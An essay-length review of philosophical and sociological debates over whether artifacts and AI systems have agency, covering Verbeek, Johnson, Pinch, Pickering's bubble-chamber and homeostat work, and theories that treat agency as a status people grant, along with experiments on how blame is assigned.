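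Peterson and Spahn reject all three of Verbeek's premises. They accept that artifacts affect people, but say the active party is whoever decided to design or sell them. They also argue that technology exists separately from people, since solar-powered satellites would keep going for decades if every human being died tomorrow. If Verbeek means that technologies consist partly of human knowledge, they reply that people also have knowledge about Saturn, which still exists separately from them. If he means that technology shapes what people count as a person or a patient, they reply that the Pope's opinions also affect what people believe, and nobody infers that the Pope and the rest of us have no separate existence.

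Verbeek takes an example from the philosopher Don Ihde. A fountain pen makes people write slowly and think over each sentence, while a word processor makes it easy to revise. Verbeek concludes that each has an intentionality. Peterson and Spahn answer that a path through an Alpine valley also steers the people who walk on it, and that calling this intentionality is misleading. They seem to be right. A pen that slows its users down isn't aiming at slow writing, and if they learn to write quickly with it, it will do nothing to slow them down again.

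The best defence of Verbeek is that he doesn't need most of the claims Peterson and Spahn attack. He wrote in 2005 that things have no intentions and can't be held responsible for what they do, as Peterson and Spahn acknowledge in a note. His ultrasound example requires only that the scanner changes what the parents have to decide. The comparison with the Pope doesn't refute that claim, because a thing can exist separately from people and still give them a new choice.

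In *Material Agency*, Kirchhoff defends this more modest kind of position. He attributes to Latour a parity argument, that when a person and a technology produce an activity together, their contributions do not differ in principle. Kirchhoff counts Verbeek among those who make a weaker claim. They hold that the person and the technology form one causal system, so an explanation that omits the technology is incomplete, but that the human body makes a special contribution that nothing else can replace. On this account, agency is an unequal relation between people and things. A blind man's cane extends his awareness to the pavement in front of him, but only while he is using it.

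Peterson and Spahn's own view is fairly close to this. Under what they call the Weak Neutrality Thesis, artifacts are never moral agents and never morally responsible, but they sometimes affect the moral evaluation of an action. Suppose a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase to kill ten million people. If the suitcase contains a small atomic bomb, the act is a catastrophe, and if it is empty, nobody gets hurt. The two acts differ only in whether there is a bomb, but anyone who gives consequences some moral weight has to judge them differently.

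Peterson and Spahn reject a position between theirs and Verbeek's. Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers hold that artifacts matter morally because they alter the range of actions open to people and how attractive each action is. The mobile phone, for instance, gave people far from home a new reason to keep in touch with their relatives. Peterson and Spahn object that new islands and storms alter a sailor's options at least as much as a faster yacht does, so the account doesn't explain what is special about artifacts. This objection works equally well against any view on which making a difference is enough for agency. It shows that the scanner is important in the same way as the weather, not that it is unimportant.

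Responsibility raises a similar problem. A gun is causally necessary for a shooting, but *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* (Giere, 2008) argues that being a causally necessary part of a whole is not sufficient for moral responsibility, even if we judge actions by their consequences. This counts against Latour's conclusion that the gunman and the gun share responsibility, but not against his observation that the man may want something different once he is holding the gun.

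### Johnson's landmine and the program that learns

Peterson and Spahn wrote about bridges, bombs and pens. Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), asks whether computers are different, and concludes that they are moral entities but not moral agents. She starts from a standard philosophical account of action, which has five conditions. An agent must have an internal mental state, including beliefs, desires and what she calls an "intending to act". There must be an outward event, such as a movement of the body, and the internal state must cause it. The event must have an effect, and the effect must fall on somebody it can help or harm.

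Johnson grants that computers plausibly meet the last four conditions. A change inside a hospital computer can switch off a life-support machine and kill a patient. But she argues that a computer has no mental states, and that even if its states counted as mental, it would have no intending to act. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both think she is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and can see a gun. John picks it up and shoots, but Jack doesn't. The difference is John's intending to act, which comes from his freedom. Johnson thinks that holding people responsible would make no sense without this kind of freedom.

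Johnson also rejects the view that computers are neutral. Designers build an artifact to respond in certain ways to certain inputs, and she says it has intentionality in that sense. A landmine may kill a child years after the war in which soldiers buried it. Neither the soldiers nor the designer meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded. Treating the explosion as a natural event, like a falling rock, would hide what they did. Johnson therefore wants moral evaluation to cover designer, artifact and user together.

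Johnson's hardest case is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in them. It learns from each attempt which technique works best on each kind of machine, so eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She says this changes nothing, because the program learns as its designer programmed it to learn, and people who release something they can't fully predict must answer for the risk they take.

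This account of responsibility is persuasive, though it might ask more of designers than they would like. Johnson's argument that computers can never be moral agents is less secure. She admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, and that nobody can know whether unpredictable computers are free in the way people are. If so, it would be safer to conclude only that no computer has yet been shown to be a moral agent. Defenders of artificial moral agents, such as Floridi and Sanders, also argue that what counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which one describes a system, and that the designer doesn't appear at some levels. Johnson replies that a description that leaves out the designers and users is the wrong one for moral questions.

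The distinction between a worm program and a landmine may be the right one for questions other than responsibility. Johnson puts the two in one category because human beings have to answer for the harm in both cases. But by the definitions used here, the worm pursues a goal, since it tries different routes into computers, and it adapts, since it changes its methods according to their effects. The landmine does neither. This difference matters to anyone trying to predict what will happen next. People who fence off a minefield can expect the mines to stay where they are, but a program that learns may get round the network defence that stopped it yesterday, even if it isn't a moral agent.

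### Intention, meaning and dependence

Trevor Pinch, a sociologist who helped found the social construction of technology approach, accepted that things affect people but thought that symmetry obscured the more interesting question of which effects people notice. *On making infrastructure visible* (Pinch, 2009) draws on his time as president of a residents' association in Ithaca, New York, which wanted to slow the traffic through its hamlet. The plan included raised sections of road, which drivers would cross slowly for fear of damaging their cars, and a roadside strip of cobbles rough enough to make cyclists ride in the main carriageway. Residents accepted the idea behind the raised sections but quarrelled bitterly about the cobbles, and one cyclist complained that the planners wanted to use cyclists as speed bumps.

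One of Pinch's two objections to Latour's idea of delegation is that it applies to nearly everything. An engineer who builds a bend in a road could have tunnelled through the hill, so one can say she delegated her intention to the bend. One can also say that somebody delegated the task of holding up the car to the road surface. If every manufactured thing that constrains people is a delegate, the word doesn't distinguish any of these things from the others.

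The other objection is that it is often unclear what intention somebody has delegated to an artifact. Pinch's neighbour replaced a wooden fence with a buried wire that shocks his dog through its collar, and put up a sign reading "Invisible Fence". Pinch wondered whether the sign was there to reassure strangers, satisfy an insurer, explain the flags used in training the dog, or advertise the manufacturer. People he asked gave different answers. He concludes that only people can read an intention into the sign, and that sociologists should restore intention and meaning to the centre of their work.

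He also offers a way to choose which effects to study. A microwave oven changes family meals, uses electricity, hums, takes up space and ruins croissants, and no analyst can follow all of its effects. Pinch would follow the ones people argue about, as they did about the cobbles. This is a sensible rule for a sociologist of planning meetings, but it misses harm to people who don't know they are being harmed or who never get to a meeting. Latour's grandmother couldn't open the door of the family house, and the door would have had that effect even if nobody had mentioned it.

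Pinch adds that if a car had a detector that automatically slowed it down for speed bumps, a human being would still have programmed the detector and made the decision. That is plainly true of a detector that follows a fixed rule. It is less clear for a system that has learned when to slow down, because its programmers may have chosen how it would learn without making, or even foreseeing, the particular decision.

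Archaeologists took up the same dispute because they work mostly with things whose makers are dead. Hodder and Lucas (2017), in *The symmetries and asymmetries of human–thing relations*, report that Bjørnar Olsen and Christopher Witmore, who defend a symmetrical archaeology, reply to their critics much as Callon and Latour did in 1992, that symmetry is only where the inquiry starts.

Ian Hodder doubts that there is much symmetry in the relations between people and things. People who domesticated plants came to rely on them for food, and then had to put more and more labour into growing them. He challenges Gavin Lucas to name a symmetrical relation. Lucas answers with the example of a hammer. It cannot exist without people, but once made it can lie unused in a workshop for centuries. People can exist without hammers but need them for a certain kind of life, though a brick will sometimes do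 instead. So each is more dependent than the other in one respect.

Lucas's answer is useful beyond archaeology because it shows that we can't say whether people and things are alike without specifying in what respect. It also separates dependence from agency. Farmers can become so dependent on a crop that they reorganise their whole year around it, without the crop pursuing anything.

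## Pickering: matter acts, but only people set goals

Andrew Pickering, a physicist turned sociologist of science, agreed with Callon and Latour that matter acts, and with their critics that things have no intentions. *The Mangle of Practice* (Pickering, 1993) combines the two ideas in a history of the bubble chamber, an instrument that physicists of the 1960s and 1970s used to photograph the paths of subatomic particles. Pickering uses "material agency" to mean the capacity of matter and machines to do things that people have to respond to.

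### How Glaser built the bubble chamber

In the early 1950s physicists wanted to study a group of newly discovered particles, which they called strange, but they had found very few examples, using cloud chambers to detect them in cosmic rays. A cloud chamber is a tank of vapour under pressure. When the pressure drops, droplets form along the path of any charged particle that has just passed through, and a camera records them as a track. Vapour weighs little, so few particles collide with it. With the same supply of particles, a target ten times as heavy gives ten times as many collisions. Donald Glaser, a young physicist at the University of Michigan, therefore set out to build something like a cloud chamber with a denser filling.

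Glaser tried one liquid or solid after another. In one attempt he hoped that passing particles would set off a chemical reaction in a liquid, and in another he tried to make a Geiger counter record tracks. These attempts failed. Pickering calls each failure a resistance, meaning a block on the path to some goal, and he calls Glaser's response, trying another material or technique, an accommodation. So far the accommodations had changed only the apparatus.

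Pickering calls the back-and-forth between resistance and accommodation "the mangle of practice", after the old device for squeezing water out of washing. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because he thinks research changes whatever goes into it, while a shirt that goes through a mangle is still a shirt.

In 1952 Glaser built a device that worked. It held a liquid under pressure at a temperature above its normal boiling point. When he released the pressure, the liquid began to boil, and the first bubbles formed along particle tracks. He used ether because it was convenient, and his prototypes were about an inch across.

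Glaser wanted to use the chamber on cosmic rays, but these arrive at unpredictable times, so expanding the chamber at random would usually produce a photograph with no tracks. Physicists using cloud chambers had solved the same problem with a trigger, an electronic detector that set off the expansion when a ray passed. Glaser wired a trigger to his chamber and got no tracks. He then tried other triggers, including one that responded to the plink of the liquid starting to boil, and added carbon dioxide to try to slow the bubbles down, but he still got no tracks.

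This resistance changed Glaser's knowledge and his goal as well as the machine. He concluded that the chamber took longer to expand than the tracks lasted, so no trigger could work. He then decided to take the chamber to a particle accelerator, where particles arrive in bunches at known times and the chamber could expand at set times. He had hoped to avoid accelerators because they meant large teams, and he wanted to go on working "in a nice peaceful environment". "I wanted to save cosmic-ray physics," he told the historian Peter Galison, whose account Pickering follows.

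Glaser met a new obstacle at accelerators, where his one-inch chamber put too little material in the beam to compete with the detectors already there. Luis Alvarez at Berkeley dealt with this by building on a large scale. He chose liquid hydrogen, which gave the most easily interpreted results but has a low density, and his chamber eventually measured 72 inches. He had at least eleven collaborators, $2.5 million from the Atomic Energy Commission and a "chief of staff" on the military model. Glaser chose liquid xenon, which is so much denser than hydrogen that a far smaller chamber would do, and he hoped a small group could run it.

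The finished xenon chamber showed no tracks. Colleagues at Los Alamos suggested adding ethylene, and tracks appeared. This accommodation changed the machine, and its success also made physicists reconsider how bubbles form and give up the explanation Glaser had relied on from the start.

Glaser's way of working had changed too. From June 1950 to November 1952 he had worked with one graduate student on a total of $2,000. The xenon project involved nine people and cost about $50,000. Glaser never planned this, and Pickering thinks he would have gone on working more or less alone if the trigger had worked. In 1960 Glaser joined the hydrogen team at Berkeley, but he disliked its size and soon left physics for molecular biology. By 1967 Alvarez himself was spending most of his time studying cosmic rays with balloons.

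The story supports Pickering's claim that human aims alone do not explain what happens in a laboratory. Glaser wanted to save small-scale physics, and that aim alone makes it hard to explain why he ended up with a staff. Part of the explanation is that the tracks lasted only briefly.

### What nobody knows in advance

Collins and Yearley argued that a sociologist must either study what scientists say about matter or defer to them about it. Pickering wrote that Callon and Latour escaped this dilemma through semiotics, the study of signs. They treated agents as figures in texts, and these figures can change from real things to social constructs and back. Pickering called the reply ingenious but also a kind of retreat. The idea that science is full of machines that do things had attracted him to actor-network theory, but the reply turned attention back to what scientists write.

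Pickering's own answer depends on time. In 1951 neither Glaser nor anyone else knew which materials would produce tracks. A sociologist watching him would have had to wait and see, and so would a physicist. Afterwards physicists could explain why one arrangement had worked and another had not. But these explanations came out of the work, so Pickering will not use them to explain how it went.

Pickering describes scientific work as tuning, like tuning a radio without knowing what the signal will sound like. One of his examples is the physician and historian Ludwik Fleck's account of the early years of the Wassermann blood test for syphilis. At first the test was positive in only 15 to 20 per cent of confirmed cases, but after many researchers had adjusted the procedure, the rate rose to 70 to 90 per cent.

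Pickering's answer resolves much of the dilemma because it lets a sociologist write that a chamber produced no tracks without taking a view on why. Collins and Yearley could still point out that somebody had to be able to recognize a track, and that Pickering got the facts from a historian who got them from physicists. But this relies on experts less than Collins and Yearley had in mind, because it is easier to check whether lines appeared in a photograph than to explain why they did not.

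Pickering's argument is weaker where it moves from "nobody knew" to "nothing determined it". He writes that the resistances "just happened", and that nothing identifiable at the start determined what form the chamber would take. But if Glaser was right about the trigger, the tracks were too short-lived for it to work even before he wired up the first one, and a physicist who had known this could have told him so. In a note, Pickering leaves open whether matter is unpredictable in itself, and observes that some magnets, cars and televisions do the same thing day after day. His claim is safer if it is about what people know at a given time. In that case, when a machine surprises its makers, this shows only that they didn't know enough about it.

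Pickering also says that resistance depends on people's goals. A tank of xenon that showed no tracks was an obstacle only because Glaser wanted tracks. Pickering therefore denies that technology develops by a logic of its own and forces itself on scientists.

He also distinguishes resistance from constraint, sociologists' usual word for whatever limits action. Constraints are supposed to be there all along, like the walls of a prison, whereas a resistance arises when somebody tries something. Early on, Glaser found that the inside of a chamber had to be extremely clean for tracks to form, and this became part of the lore of the subject. The big chambers that Alvarez wanted would need joints between metal and glass, which made them dirty in the technical sense. A. J. Schwemin, a technician at Berkeley, ignored the rule and built a fairly large dirty chamber. It worked, so the supposed constraint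 did not hold, at least for that design.

### Why televisions have no plans

Up to this point Pickering treats people and matter alike, since neither Glaser nor the chamber controlled what happened. He then breaks this symmetry, which he jokingly calls a sin. He had to know what Glaser intended to understand Glaser's work, but he did not need to know the chamber's intentions. People, he says, "construct goals that refer to presently nonexistent future states" and then try to bring those states about. He sees no reason to think that televisions or DNA molecules do this.

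The historians Simon Schaffer and Steven Shapin had urged Pickering to go further and stop calling matter an agent, because agency and intention belong together. Pickering answered that people have long used the word without implying any intention. In 1841 the philosopher William Whewell wrote that various "agencies" could do the same work, including men, horses, water, wind and steam. This is a good defence of the word, but it also confirms that Pickering's material agency is only thin agency. The sociologist Malcolm Ashmore had tried instead to preserve the symmetry between people and things by attributing intentions to a cat flap, which Pickering found "brave and amusing" but not very persuasive.

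In Pickering's account, people construct goals by modelling them on things that already exist. Glaser had worked with cloud chambers as a student, and he imagined a detector that was like them but denser. Pickering stresses that a model does not determine what people will do with it. Glaser, Alvarez and a group in Chicago all started from the same prototype but set themselves quite different goals.

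Glaser also gave up a goal when he couldn't reach it. He was looking for a new means to the same end while he tried one trigger after another, but he changed the end itself when he abandoned cosmic rays for the accelerator. Pickering concedes that the line between means and ends is not always clear, but he needs both kinds of change to tell the story. In Pickering's view, only people have goals, but machines help to change those goals, much as Latour said the gun does.

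Pickering says he sees no reason to believe that televisions or bubble chambers set goals, but he never argues that no machine could. His asymmetry thus rests on a fact about the machines he considered. It seems to follow, although he does not draw the conclusion himself, that a different machine could remove it. Such a machine would have to form an aim from what it found around it, work towards that aim, and replace it with another when something blocked the way. The rest of his account, including what he says about televisions and about xenon's need for ethylene, could stay as it is.

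Pickering describes Glaser's intentions in terms of modelling, trying and revising, which an observer can look for in a machine. A theory of the bubble chamber can't establish whether AI systems now do these things, so the systems themselves have to be examined. Pickering may have something deeper in mind, because he introduces the point by saying that human beings live in time in a particular way. Perhaps he thinks the future matters to people as it cannot matter to a machine, but he doesn't develop that view.

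Pickering's view only partly supports the reply to Harari that artifacts have always acted. He agrees that they have, but as far as he could see, none of them set goals.

### Dyes, explosions and islands of stability

In later work Pickering put much less weight on intention. In *Living in the Material World*, a paper for a Paris management workshop, Pickering (2012) urges social scientists to stop thinking of agency as will or calculation and to start from performance, meaning doing things that have consequences. Rocks, cats, stars, machine tools and television sets all perform in this sense. At this level, he says, people are not different in kind from everything else. He now speaks of a "dance of agency" as well as a mangle. One of his examples is a bonsai tree, which puts out shoots in unexpected places while its grower trims them, and the grower's idea of how the tree should look changes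 along the way.

His main industrial example is the synthetic dye industry. The chemist William Perkin was trying to make quinine, a malaria drug, when he happened on a substance that dyed cloth mauve. Early attempts to produce it in factories led to explosions that destroyed lives and property, until Perkin and others found ways to cool the ingredients so that they did not boil violently. Pickering notes that chemical factories still explode a century and a half later, and he adds the examples of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the nuclear accident at Fukushima. He finds it odd that social scientists deny that matter has agency while engineers work so hard to contain it. He says maintenance schedules would make no sense unless matter did things that people had not intended.

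Pickering uses the term "island of stability" for a situation in which people manage to contain matter for a while. He holds that containment necessarily fails from time to time. His examples show that it has failed in some places, but not that it must. An operator may close a plant before anything goes wrong, and engineers can make failures rarer even if they cannot rule them out. His claim that matter can do enormous harm without any purpose is better supported, since a corroding pipe can flood a beach with oil.

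Like Johnson's landmine, though, the pipe doesn't respond to the precautions people take against it, and Pickering's vocabulary of performance has no obvious way to describe this. In the same paper he describes slot machines that do respond to people, with software that speeds up or slows down play to suit the gambler's habits. Yet he presents them as one more dance of agency, like the bonsai.

### Tortoises and homeostats

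Pickering (2010) had already described machines that were much harder to class with televisions. *The Cybernetic Brain* is about a group of British researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In 1948, two of them built devices that seemed to behave with a purpose.

Grey Walter's "tortoises" were small wheeled robots that steered round obstacles and homed in on lights. They sometimes surprised Walter, and when he gave one a circuit that let it learn, he reported that he could no longer make sense of its behaviour.

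Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist, built the homeostat in his spare time as a model of how a brain adapts. It became famous immediately, and in December 1948 the *Daily Herald* ran a front-page headline that the "clicking brain" was cleverer than man's. Ashby speculated that a later machine of the kind might explore subjects too complex for human beings. He suggested that "the simplest way to find out" how that would end "is to make the thing and see".

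Each homeostat took in one electric current and put out another. Pickering (2010), in a talk about Ashby, lists parts including a needle that dipped into water with a voltage across it, a relay from the post office and a stepping switch. A single unit did nothing of interest, so Ashby connected four, feeding the output of each into the other three. Any movement in one unit then disturbed the others, and their changes affected the first unit in turn.

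A reader's notes on Pickering's cybernetics, posted online as *Pickering*, explain how the four units searched for stability:

1. If all the needles settled near the middle of their range, the system was stable and nothing further happened.
2. If a needle swung too far from the middle, the relay in that unit tripped.
3. The unit then rewired itself at random, so that it responded differently to the same currents.
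4. If the needles still did not settle, a relay tripped again, and the process went on until they did.

Ashby called such a system ultrastable. An ordinary stable system returns to balance after a knock, as a pendulum does. The homeostat could also find a new way of balancing when the old one no longer worked.

Each unit of the homeostat had 25 possible settings, so four units had only 390,625 combinations. The machine switched between them at random, and if none could cope with a disturbance, it would keep switching without success. In the notes to *What Is Agency?*, Pickering (2023) calls this a sawn-off version of a truly open-ended search.

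Even so, the homeostat is both goal-directed and adaptive, whereas a thermostat, like the sat-nav, is only goal-directed. As Pickering puts it, "A thermostat responds to its environment; a homeostat interrogates it." A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching the heating on and off, and it follows the same procedure however badly that works.

The 2023 article makes much the same distinctions in its own terms. It begins with the minimal agency of anything that does something, then examines what must be added to get goals and adaptation. Pickering compares the thermostat with an experiment in which physicists looked for free quarks, particles with a third of the charge of an electron. They floated grains of graphite, and later small steel cylinders, in a magnetic field and measured how these moved between two charged plates. The apparatus repeatedly surprised them. At one stage they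 got credible results by moving the plates further apart, although theory indicated that the plates should be as close together as possible. Yet Pickering writes that the apparatus had "no intrinsic goal" and that only the physicists had a purpose.

Pickering thinks the thermostat has an intrinsic goal because of how its parts fit together. The switch controls the heating, the heating warms the room, and the room's temperature acts back on the switch. The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson had argued that organisms have purposes of their own, whereas machines have only the purposes people give them. Pickering finds this claim about machines forced when it is applied to thermostats, tortoises and homeostats.

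Like Latour's crashed computer, the quark apparatus could surprise people without pursuing a goal. A good thermostat pursues a goal but behaves predictably, while Walter's learning tortoise both pursued a goal and surprised its maker.

The cyberneticians did not describe their machines as Pickering does. Pickering (2025) freely admits in *Pickering's Cybernetics* that he made up the story that unites them, in which people and things find out about each other in an unknowable world. The homeostat works the same way whether or not we accept this interpretation.

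### Does the asymmetry survive?

If a thermostat has a goal, Pickering can no longer say that only people have purposes. He can still say, as he did in 1993, that only people set goals. A person sets the thermostat's temperature. The homeostat changes its own wiring, but its goal is always to bring its currents to rest. Glaser also tried one trigger after another, but he changed his goal too when he gave up on cosmic rays. Pickering does not make this comparison, but by his 1993 standard the asymmetry between people and things holds for all the machines he discusses.

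The 2012 paper is harder to interpret, but in it Pickering seems to set the asymmetry between people and matter aside rather than drop it. He does call the belief in human exceptionalism "nonsense", and those who hold it claim such things as will, intention, goals and plans for people. But he says that people are the same as everything else "at the level of performance", which leaves room for them to differ at some other level. He also still relies on intentions when he tells a story. Mauve was a surprise because Perkin, unlike the chemicals in the flask, was trying to make quinine.

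His recent work on the environment takes the same view, with one exception. Pickering (2025), in *Acting with the World*, distinguishes acting on nature, which means imposing a plan, from acting with it, which means finding out how it tends to behave and adjusting to that. *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene*, an essay from the same year, summarises his main example. The Glen Canyon Dam, completed in 1963, held back the sediment that the Colorado River used to carry, and the sandbanks downstream began to wash away. In 1983 an emergency release of water happened to rebuild some of them. The dam's operators then began to stage floods, studying the effects of each one and adjusting the next accordingly. Eventually they learned to time the floods for when two tributaries were bringing down extra sediment after heavy rain.

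Pickering calls this finding out "what nature wants to do", and compares the operators to homeostats. "Wants" need not imply a goal, since he explains it by the Chinese idea of *shi*, the tendency of things to go one way rather than another. Water tends to drop its sand in a particular bend, but the operators wanted the beaches. The exception is his discussion of Amazonian shamans, who deal with spirits that can choose to help or kill them. Choosing is more than a tendency, and here Pickering does speak of a symmetry between human and nonhuman agency, but he makes no such claim for machines.

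None of these works applies the idea to present-day AI. The 2023 article appeared when chatbots were already famous, but it mentions AI only in a note contrasting cybernetics with the older tradition of symbolic AI, which concentrated on representation and thought instead of performance. Pickering comes closest to a view on the subject in the 2012 paper, where he describes how Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, looked in the late 1950s for a replacement for the managers of a factory. Beer rejected computers because they do what people program them to do and cannot radically reconfigure themselves in response to something truly new. He experimented with ponds instead, getting water fleas to swallow iron filings so that he could influence them with magnets, but the fleas excreted the iron and turned the water brown. Pickering reports Beer's objection to computers without disputing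 it. The objection is a good one against a program that follows fixed rules, but weaker against one that changes through learning, as Walter's tortoise already did.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), argue that agency is not a property of an individual AI model, and cite Pickering's 2023 article against the assumption that agency sits inside an individual. The article partly supports them. Pickering says that activity is everywhere and that agents come into being and fade away as arrangements of things become more or less stable. But he adds that it is reasonable to call a machine an agent while its arrangement is stable, and his thermostat has a goal whether or not anyone thinks it does.

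*Orientation* (2026), an essay on working with AI, uses the mangle for the opposite purpose, to present AI as "a new kind of participant" in the making of knowledge and more than another tool. It calls working with AI a mangle of practice. Yet Glaser's chamber was a participant in this sense seventy years earlier, and *The Mangle in Practice* (2009) finds mangles in pig farming, Chinese medicine and the policing of domestic violence. Almost anything people work with can resist them, so AI's resistance cannot make it a new kind of participant.

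## The view that agency is granted by others, not possessed

Latour, Collins and Pickering disagree about which things act, but all of them try to find out by examining what people and things do. Some sociologists and anthropologists instead ask when people treat something as an agent. Timaite and Castelle apply this approach to AI. In their view, other people confer agency, chiefly by holding someone or something answerable for what happens, so agency can vary with the observer and the situation.

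Much of this view comes from linguistic anthropology. In some languages, such as Samoan, grammar gives clues about whom a speaker regards as an agent. "The boy" may take one form in "the boy threw the rock" and another in "the boy fell". English speakers don't have to mark the difference and can easily leave the agent out.

### What AI researchers have called an agent

To find out what AI researchers mean by "agency", Timaite and Castelle followed citations in both directions from well-cited papers and chose a few influential definitions. They compared these on a grid adapted from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman. Half of the grid covers flexibility, which means controlling whether a behaviour occurs, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. The other half covers accountability, which means whether others praise or blame the agent and whether it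 has rights and duties to act as it does. A bus driver has all of these. She controls the bus, plans her braking, expects complaints if she misses a stop, and has a duty to make it.

All six definitions from the mid-1990s include control and composition, but none includes rights, or praise and blame. Only the definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studied systems of interacting programs, includes anticipation and duty. On his account, an agent that has benefited from another's action may owe a favour in return. The definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook is much broader. It covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would seem to include a thermostat.

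The researchers also disagreed about autonomy. Russell and Norvig held that a system could be autonomous while pursuing a goal somebody else had chosen. The roboticist Tim Smithers required an autonomous system's behaviour to originate in the system itself, and complained that his colleagues' loose use of the word made autonomous systems hard to tell from self-regulating ones.

Timaite and Castelle conclude that this notion of agency is incoherent because it leaves out social relations. The grid does show that the definitions conflict. But the claim that nearly all of them omit something essential assumes that accountability is fundamental to agency, and Russell and Norvig could reasonably reject that assumption. They were describing programs that people might build, and didn't need to settle who should be held accountable when one goes wrong. The flexibility half of the grid also counts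 against the view it is meant to support, because it lists capacities, and users can't give a program the ability to anticipate their reactions just by believing that it has it.

More recent writers on AI often describe agency as a matter of degree. Alan Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 of systems with "increasing agency", and an OpenAI paper of the same year called "agenticness" a potentially helpful property. Against this, Timaite and Castelle cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency is not a measurable quantity and that it isn't useful to talk of having more or less of it.

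The objection works well against giving agency a single score. A chess program plans many moves ahead but can only move chess pieces, while an office program may plan badly and still be able to email every customer. There is no way to say which has more agency overall. The objection works less well against comparisons in one respect. A delivery robot that can get round both a pallet and a locked door has more ways of reaching the shelf than one that can only get round the pallet.

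Researchers who study how people attribute agency also find it useful to treat agency as a matter of degree. *Human and Non-Human Agency as Practical Accomplishment* (Habscheid, Hector and Hrncal, 2023) examines how people using smart speakers ascribe agency to them and withdraw it again, and calls this agency "graduated".

### Who gains when a machine takes the blame

Timaite and Castelle reject both main approaches to agency in the earlier literature. They object that analytic philosophers, who explain agency by intentions, tend to take the human adult as the standard without examining it, and so risk excluding children. They prefer ANT's treatment of agency as an effect of many participants, but think ANT also leaves the categories of human and nonhuman unexamined and doesn't adequately address power and accountability.

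The sociologist Monica Casper had made the accountability objection thirty years earlier in *Reframing and grounding nonhuman agency* (1994), which asks what makes a foetus an agent. In Timaite and Castelle's summary, Casper argues that who counts as an agent is a political question as well as an empirical one, because crediting nonhumans with agency can draw attention away from the people who hold power and should answer for how they use it.

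In *Human-machine autonomies*, Suchman and Weber (2016) aim to strengthen the case against automating weapons. The opening pages, reproduced in Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line*, start from the law of war. Killing in war can be lawful only if the attacker can tell combatants from everyone else, and human beings must be accountable for it. Suchman and Weber propose to treat autonomy as an effect of how people talk about, build and use weapons, rather than as something inside a weapon. On their account, people and machines act inseparably in modern war, but the law must still identify the human part. Holding both views is harder than holding either one, but it avoids the problem that Latour's citizen-gun would create for a court.

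Geographical Imaginations sets their argument beside remarks by Itzhar Jona of Israel Aerospace Industries. Jona said an armed drone "thinks and decides for itself", and saw it as an advantage that the operator doesn't have to deal with "all sorts of dilemmas". In that sales talk, saying that the machine decides relieves the person who launched it of those dilemmas.

Companies could gain in the same way, and some have already argued in legal disputes that they are not responsible for what their AI told people. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether wording alone shifts blame. Students read a story in which a program called Dr. A.I. recommended a dangerous cold remedy and one person died. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error", and in the other the program generated a recommendation and the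 company was more prominent. The 122 students in the final sample then rated everyone's responsibility from 1 to 100.

The experiment gives only weak support to the fear that a company can escape blame by making its product the subject of the sentence. In a regression that controlled for the students' experience with AI, those who read that Dr. A.I. had made the error held the company less responsible. But without that adjustment, the company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording (72) than with the other (69). Students on average blamed the company most, whichever version they read.

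### Agency as a licence

*The Matrix of AI Agency* (Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski, 2024) describes agency as a social status, a licence to perform actions that an entity acquires in social practices and that others continue to monitor. The paper distinguishes agents from non-agents, and one type of agent from another, by the abilities that people attribute to an entity and by its relative power in social networks.

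How intelligent a machine seems need not match how much power it has. Customers might think a hypothetical bank's fraud filter is stupid even as it blocks their cards, while a chatbot might seem brilliant to everyone who talks to it and have no power over anything. Anicker and colleagues also hold that not every entity can grant agency. In the bank example, customers can complain about the filter, but the bank decides whether it may block cards.

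Timaite and Castelle want governments to take the word "licence" more or less literally. They cite the precedent of California, which requires insurance for driverless cars and has both granted and revoked permission for them to operate within limits. They oppose legal personhood for AI because it would permit "agency washing", in which a company escapes liability by attributing an action to its product. An AI system has no money to pay damages, and they cite legal scholars who think existing rules that make one party answer for another's acts can deal with this.

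The proposal is sensible, though it fits awkwardly with the theory behind it. Timaite and Castelle predict that AI agency will make sense only once people consistently hold the systems themselves accountable, which is close to what a company engaged in agency washing would want. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) examines a possible solution, the view that people should treat certain AI systems as moral agents because doing so benefits those the systems affect. On this view, the humans who are causally accountable still receive the blame or credit, even if they never intended what the system did. The paper's meta-analysis of psychological experiments finds that people already judge in roughly this way. If so, crediting a machine with agency need not excuse anyone, provided that the law still holds the people behind it responsible.

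### Why people disagree about the same chatbot

If agency lies in a program's properties, then when two people disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent, one of them is mistaken. The licence theory predicts such disagreement. Fabian Anicker and Florian Golo Flaßhoff looked for it in an experiment with ChatGPT, described in their chapter of Bauer and Schiele's *AI and Common Sense* (2024). Timaite and Castelle report that some participants treated the chatbot as an agent in their answers to a questionnaire afterwards, and others did not.

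Experience with AI may account for some of the variation, but its effect doesn't always run in the same direction. In Petersen and Almor's experiment, students who had less experience with AI held Dr. A.I. more responsible. But a survey described by the University of Waterloo found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Perhaps familiarity makes people less inclined to blame a chatbot and more inclined to see it as a companion.

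Calling a device AI can also change how people assign responsibility. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people to judge a driver whose car had an AI warning system that could only alert the driver, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. When the system was active and the car crashed anyway, people rated it 47 points more responsible, on a 200-point scale, than when it was inactive, and rated the driver 28 points less responsible. When the driver avoided the crash, the system's rating rose by 137 points. Another 194 people read the crash stories without the AI label and did not divide responsibility in this way, though both groups regarded the device as a tool.

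This is the best evidence for the view that people grant agency, since the device in the story did the same thing each time. It isn't conclusive, because the label may have led readers to assume that an AI system, unlike a mechanical one, can judge a situation. They would then have been responding to a supposed property of the machine.

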